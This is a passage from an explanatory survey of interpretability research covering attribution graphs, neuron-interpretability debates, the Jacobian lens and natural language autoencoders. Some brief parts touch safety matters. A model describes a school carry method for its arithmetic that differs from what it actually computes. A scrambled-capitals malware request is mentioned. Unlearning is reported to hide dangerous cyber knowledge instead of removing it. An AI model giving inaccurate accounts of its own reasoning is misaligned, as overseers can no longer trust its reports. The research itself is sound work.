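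They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph does include a step that combines 6 and 9, but instead of a carry it has a parallel estimate of the total. The graph for "95" in this longer prompt contained the same addition features as before, so asking in conversation had not switched the model to the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do arithmetic in a separate process, so nothing in training required the two to match.

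The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts, such as in the citation "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", just before the model completes the year 1995. The journal began around 1960, so volumes with numbers ending in 6 appear in years ending in 5. Replacing this feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the most likely year to 1998, with a probability of 67%. This is good evidence that the feature's label describes the operation and not just the format of the first prompt.

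### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced the choice of "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line. There, several words before the rhyme, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the last word at the end of the line, where features for rhyme and meaning could combine to favour "rabbit".

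They then intervened at the line break. When the line was written as far as "starving", suppressing the "rabbit" features lowered the probability of "rabbit" from 81% to 2% and raised that of "habit" from 19% to 95%. When the model had written only "His hunger was", the same intervention changed the rest of the line to "a powerful habit". The features therefore affect the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In a related test, the researchers activated features for "green" at different tokens, and only activating them at the line break had any effect.

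Across 25 other poems, inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. In the main example, Lindsey and colleagues multiplied activations by ten or more, so the caveat about steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature applies here too. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacks the right features for the other poems, or the model does not always choose its rhyme in advance.

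*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes later work by Hanna and Ameisen that makes the standard for identifying rhyme planning more explicit. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must causally affect the word it writes. The "rabbit" features meet both conditions.

### What a graph leaves out

The Anthropic researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes. The method had handled prompts of only up to about a hundred tokens, and each graph explains a single output token, so it is poorly suited to reasoning spread over several paragraphs.

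Some of the failures occur because attention is frozen. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that a head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The older account of induction heads does explain this. In GPT-2's choice between Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads also act by changing where other heads attend, so a graph of this kind would miss their main contribution.

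The graph can omit important parts of the model's computation. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it traces the answer "B" to the token for option B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers manually found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. This is difficult because there are so many pairs. With 200 active features at each of two tokens, a single head has 40,000. One head's score may also explain little if several heads jointly perform the computation. Later research, cited in *CLT-Forge* (2026) as *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, takes up this approach.

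Error terms leave another gap, because they feed into the graph but their causes cannot be traced. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

Graphs also show only active features, although the absence of a feature can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to notice that these features are missing. They can find them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented name, "Michael Batkin".

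### One prompt is not an algorithm

The local replacement model resembles a tangent to a curve. The tangent to y = x² at x = 3 is y = 6x − 9, which gives the correct value of 9 at x = 3 but gives 21 instead of 25 at x = 5. Similarly, a graph's attention patterns and error terms hold for one prompt, and another prompt can need a different graph even if the model solves both by the same method.

Feature splitting makes graphs harder to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the groups shared across languages were active for all three prompts, but only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

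The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could reveal a general algorithm. Most are hard to interpret, partly because two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. The weights were easier to interpret when the researchers looked only at features active on addition problems, which are a small and well-defined set of inputs. They found the same connections between lookup and sum features across many pairs of numbers.

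### Replication and open tools

The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a circuit in GPT-2 Small that had already been traced by hand. The circuit handles prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and Conmy and colleagues had also used it to test ACDC. Earlier work had found neurons that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire reported that its transcoder reached 59% token accuracy and that the resulting graph let it find features that favour large numbers without task-specific experiments.

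But the features only partly matched the known neurons. One of the most influential promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another affected the logits only when the starting year was 11, so it acted more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire selected these features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

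Other researchers can now run such studies on open models. The library *circuit-tracer* computes and displays attribution graphs and lets users test hypotheses by changing features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, reports that several groups have implemented the method and that the library supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a Gemma model that also processes images, though human experts still derive the final circuit. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* reports that its transcoders recover 82–89% of the original performance of a model trained on proteins.

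### Do transcoders take the model's own steps?

Newer transcoders leave less of the computation to error terms. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes doesn't come from error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a budget of active features, and its transcoder scores 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. A cross-layer transcoder with the same total budget, but a fixed number of active features in each layer, scores 0.577 and 0.894.

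A graph with few error terms can still describe the wrong mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by ablating features in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Predictions about a feature's effect a few layers later are therefore more reliable than predictions about long chains.

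The cross-layer design may distort the chains. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. An early feature that writes directly to a late layer can make the features in between unnecessary, much as the Copenhagen chain collapsed into one layer. The paper gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

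This distortion removes intermediate steps but does not invent them, so it gives no reason to doubt the Texas step. But it weakens the evidence for the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, since a direct edge in the graph could represent a longer path in the model.

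## The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders add a second network to the one being studied. Researchers turned to them because many had concluded that single neurons are too confusing to interpret. Much of the early evidence for this came from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. The best-known example was a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

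### Images that activate one neuron

One way to find out what a neuron detects is to build an image that activates it as strongly as possible. This technique, feature visualisation, starts from random noise, calculates how the neuron's activation a would change if each pixel x got slightly brighter, and adjusts the pixels to match:

x′ = x + α ∂a/∂x

Here α is the step size. Repeating the step for one of the curve detectors produces an image full of curves. Olah and colleagues count this as causal evidence, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation.

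The finished image can leave out a second kind of object that also activates the neuron, so researchers also look at the photographs that activate it most. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves at many angles. They gradually rotated photographs too, and as one detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose.

The same tests worked for neurons nobody had expected. One family responds to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

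### Cars among the dogs

A neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights show that it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The circuit for dog heads is more elaborate, with one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

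The car neuron fed into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, although Olah and colleagues had expected another pure car detector there. They explained that the network can save neurons this way because cars and dogs rarely appear together and later layers can still distinguish them. They called this superposition and used the car circuit as their example.

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that some shared property explains this, because feature visualisation produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" such a network into pure features, which researchers later attempted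 with sparse autoencoders.

### Neuron descriptions written by GPT-4

Language models seemed to have the same problem. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model in three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees texts marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 uses only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other texts.
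3. The description gets a score for how well the guesses match the real activations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one description, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Descriptions for just over 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, but the vast majority scored poorly. The method also did worse on larger models.

Even the high scores were doubtful. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether a neuron was active on all texts about the described concept and no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. The most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

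The failures could mean that neurons have no simple meaning, or that the method was too weak to find one. OpenAI pointed out that its descriptions covered only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

Work from 2026 bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that researchers can label neurons accurately, that they can read the circuits neurons form, and that they can use these circuits to predict a model's overall behaviour. A neuron's label can be right even if the circuit around the neuron is too large to read, and reading the circuit for one task may not help researchers predict the model's behaviour on other tasks.

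### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and Olah had misread the car circuit. If the network had stored the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combined activity. Cammarata found no such neuron and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

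Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Olah and colleagues had ruled out this kind of shared property in 2020, and a V shape does not obviously explain the neuron's response to furry legs.

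Cammarata's retrained networks are stronger evidence than either reinterpretation. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data but added design changes other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in the new version. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the new one should have been hard to interpret too, because it has the same number of neurons.

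He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks' neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specialised ones. The superposition account predicts instead that smaller networks will mix more unrelated things. These results depend on a person's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and an image classifier has far less to represent than a language model.

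Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated meanings. But a chain of plausible steps can connect almost any two concepts, so this explanation is convincing only where the stages are observed during training, as Cammarata says they were in the neurons he followed.

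### Labels for neurons in language models

Many current language models use neurons with two inputs. A neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if u is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. Researchers therefore often label the positive and negative sides, or poles, separately.

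In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand 2% to 4% of poles. About 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata had started.

The two figures come from different models and rely on different standards. Cammarata warns that his figure depends on what researchers count as a single function and on how many weak activations they include. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool missed this connection because it considered only the preceding text.

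Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron's function by its connections instead of by the topics of the texts that activate it. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, or experts, and a router selects a few for each token. The researchers traced which earlier neurons caused an activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

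AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
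- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is a counterpart of feature visualisation for text, and both methods give causal evidence about what activates the neuron. The detection test is easier than its score suggests, because random text seldom mentions Colorado and even a vague description would do well. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature can also give little information about the feature's effects, as Anthropic found with its lookalike features.

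Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid part of this problem by labelling each neuron's output. They used the Jacobian lens to translate each neuron's output vector into tokens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not include the name.

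Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. But this standard judges neurons by their outputs, while 4e:55 became famous for the inputs it responds to. The "John" neuron has one meaning by the output standard, even though it responds to both hacking software and the Bible, which would once have made it a typical polysemantic neuron.

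### Circuits made of neurons

Months before the dispute, Arora, Wu and colleagues had asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) whether circuits need learned features at all. They used sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". For each type of sentence, they scored the components of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of singular and plural examples, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set all the others to their averages. They tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

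Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than sparse autoencoders partly because they used the entries of the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, rather than the activations of the neurons themselves. One neuron can affect every entry of that vector, so a simple change in the neurons can look complicated there. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

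The researchers closed the remaining gap by scoring neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients. RelP treats the nonlinear steps as fixed at their values for each example, much as attribution graphs do with attention, so it needs only one backward pass per example. Integrated gradients needed ten in their setup. With RelP, about 200 neurons out of roughly 459,000 were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, which made the neuron circuits about as small as those made of autoencoder features. Neuron circuits also need no error terms, because neurons are parts of the model itself.

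Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method found 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron for naming capitals often made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

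Two models and two methods gave the same groups, which is good evidence for the intermediate step through Texas. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, since the researchers needed about 100,000 of them to recover just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb in the verb task.

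Facts also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues wanted to know how many neurons the model needs for ordinary text, not just for one task. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

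*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took this 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, need to stay within it. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which do not use experts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
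|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron verb circuit, which only had to choose between two forms of a verb. Arora and colleagues also held the other neurons at their averages, which preserves whatever those neurons contribute to every sentence.

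The 7.8% figure also depends on how researchers count neurons. Tigges and colleagues did not alter one expert that is active for every token. inneratom-ai found that when that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

The router may also account for some of the apparent tidiness. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The team has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, nor tested Cammarata's 90% figure. Its results therefore limit the second claim, that people can read circuits, but do not show that the labels are wrong.

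Clean neurons would not settle the question of superposition either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs much more compression and using superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons could be readable, while interpreting the stream, from which Templeton and colleagues extracted the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, would still require a dictionary.

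### From parts to whole behaviours

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly object to what readers might conclude from it about whole models. The summary of MIT Technology Review's report gives three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture.

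None of them dismisses interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts wrote that the field's success stories were increasing fast. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Hilton's organisation tries to explain networks completely, and its researchers could not do so for one with 432 parameters. A label such as "Titanic" describes a neuron's main function, but it does not explain how thousands of weights produce each activation or how the neuron combines with others. Cammarata says that his findings are not a full solution and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

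Nanda's team had turned away from complete explanation before the essay appeared. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also shifted its priorities towards nearer-term safety work.

Predicting whole behaviours matters most in untested situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped to predict harmful behaviour. Neuron descriptions are based on samples of text, and OpenAI warned in 2023 that even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar text because it only describes a correlation. Tigges and colleagues' interventions partly answer that objection for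 single neurons, but they do not test predictions about what a model will do in a new situation.

Neurons can still be useful for narrower tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training a new tool. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

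Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of further-trained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide dangerous cybersecurity knowledge rather than remove it.

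## Translating internal activations into words

To find out what a neuron or feature represents, researchers usually collect texts that activate it and describe what those texts have in common. Other methods translate an activation directly into words. Some return a ranked list of tokens, and others return whole sentences, which are easier to read but harder to check. Shone and Dunlap used a method of the first kind, the Jacobian lens, to label neurons by their output.

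### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens skips a model's remaining layers and converts the residual stream after an earlier layer directly into logits, using the same token vectors that the model normally applies to the final stream. It works well in late layers, where little computation remains. Earlier layers can represent the same concepts along different directions, so the lens often returns meaningless fragments there.

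The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to make the lens's prediction match the model's final output. This makes it good at predicting the answer but poor at showing the steps before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a prompt with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars". With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 on. The logit lens shows both "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

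### Averaging the Jacobian

The same paper, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It uses derivatives to estimate how a small change to an activation would affect the model's output. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, here of every number in the final stream with respect to every number in the earlier one. The J-lens uses an average:

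J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by the matrix and treat the result as a final stream:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h))

W contains the stored vectors for all tokens, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The readout is the list of highest-scoring tokens. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

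Averaging over many texts separates a concept from how any one text uses it. In a hypothetical example, researchers slightly strengthen a direction that represents France in three texts and record how three logits change.

| Text | "France" | "Paris" | "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| About capitals | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| About languages | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| About holiday plans | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +1 | +1 |

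In the first text alone, the direction would seem to mean "Paris". Only "France" gains in all three, so it has the highest average.

The average includes later positions because a model often works out a concept before it outputs the word. After "the animal that spins webs", the next word is unlikely to be "spider", but "spider" may well follow later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mathematically breaks down the average over future outputs into predictions of a few concepts over a short horizon, which suggests that a readout mostly reflects what the model might output soon. The paper also proposes a modified lens that is significantly better at finding correct intermediate concepts.

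Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six. It outperformed the logit lens modestly on two-step factual questions and substantially on rhymes and order of operations in arithmetic. Even a J-lens computed from only ten texts outperformed both other lenses. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The tuned lens learns which outputs usually accompany an activation, so it can predict the answer early, while the J-lens estimates only the direct effect of a small change to the activation.

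### The J-space

At each layer, the J-lens assigns every token a direction, called its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so with enough of these vectors it may be possible to build any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a small number of them can produce:

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with no negative c

Here each v is a J-lens vector, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space resembles the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that each direction is already labeled with a word and needs no training.

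In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readouts are mostly noise before about layer 38 and show the next token after about layer 92. Between those layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at each position, but they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers were looking for a parallel to conscious access in humans, so they wanted to know whether the model reasons specifically with this small part of its activations.

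### Replacing a spider with an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant". They measured how much of each J-lens vector the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged:

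h′ = h + (c_ant − c_spider)(v_spider − v_ant)

For example, let v_spider be (1, 0, 0), v_ant be (1, 1, 0) and h be (3, 1, 5). Then h equals 2 × v_spider + 1 × v_ant plus a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the two coefficients gives 1 × v_spider + 2 × v_ant plus the same remainder, which equals (3, 2, 5). When the researchers swapped the two coefficients at every token position, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

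They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each with a random replacement of the same kind. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against at least two ways of explaining the effects of such swaps without a genuine intermediate step. First, the vector for "spider" might contain a trace of "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps the numbers. Second, the model might work in parallel. For a question about the capital of an unnamed country, it could activate a general direction for Chinese things and another for capitals, which together point to "Beijing". Under either explanation, the two swaps should work at similar depths.

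An arithmetic prompt provides stronger evidence. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 ranks 21 first at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The researchers checked this order without the lens by adding to the model's activations the difference between average activations for prompts with different intermediate values. Changing the 21 affected the answer only when done around layer 71, and changing the 42 only around layer 79.

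In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. If the swaps only pushed the model towards particular outputs, the result would not depend on which number 63 replaced. Replacing the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

The evidence from translation is weaker. When the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Replacing "big" with "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model may work partly in English, but words with the same meaning in two languages may also have overlapping directions, so the swap could act on the Chinese word directly. English tokens might also rank higher just because their vectors are longer.

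### How much depends on the J-space

The swaps show that J-lens directions affect the answer, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways and subtracted the average for all concepts. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a part outside it. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the matching answer on 90 two-step questions.

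| Swapped | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 28% |
| Part outside, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the part outside the J-space mostly works by changing what later layers write into it.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for the model's ten most likely next tokens. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text hardly changed. On translation, summaries and sonnets, the altered Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than the smaller, unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics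 problems fell less when the model wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

This pattern could arise partly because some tasks are harder and more easily disrupted. A more controlled experiment compared tasks that rely on the same information. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the swap changed almost every answer that required naming or reasoning about the language, but hardly affected continuations. The model therefore also represents the language somewhere the swap does not affect, and it uses that representation to continue the text.

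### Missing words and noisy directions

The J-lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and the reader has to guess the rest. For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens". They had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, then used the activations at the end of the passages to find a direction for each word. On questions whose intermediate concept was one to four tokens long, the J-lens got worse as the concept got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens requires hundreds of model runs per word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

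A readout is also an unordered list, so it might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers do not know whether these are noise or contain something that people fail to recognise.

Noise causes more trouble when researchers use the directions to change a model. Removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept behind, and strengthening the edit to compensate also increases the error. One experiment swapped the directions for countries, months, animals and number words while the model processed prompts such as "the capital of France is". The answer that fit the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when the strength was doubled. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for number words. Swaps tended to fail where the activation contained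 little of the original concept's J-lens vector. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the J-lens vectors don't match.

Barez and colleagues consider the J-lens a useful tool for interventions, unlike the two earlier lenses. It also needs no labelled examples, so researchers can use it to generate hypotheses with little effort. But a surprising word in a readout still needs an independent test.

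### Describing an activation in sentences

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, can express relations that a list of tokens cannot. Anthropic published the method in May 2026. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, an NLA consists of two language models that learn together:

1. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation in place of one token's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
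2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training compares the rebuilt vector ĥ with the original h and adjusts both models to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The setup resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in place of the list of active features.

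The reconstruction error can be low even if the text is false or unreadable. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text, and first trained both models on the resulting summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. In some early runs without the first stage, the descriptions became garbled even though reconstruction improved.

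The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Generating the descriptions is also slow, so researchers can cover only parts of a long transcript. By comparison, a J-lens readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, followed by the model's usual output step.

### Checking the descriptions

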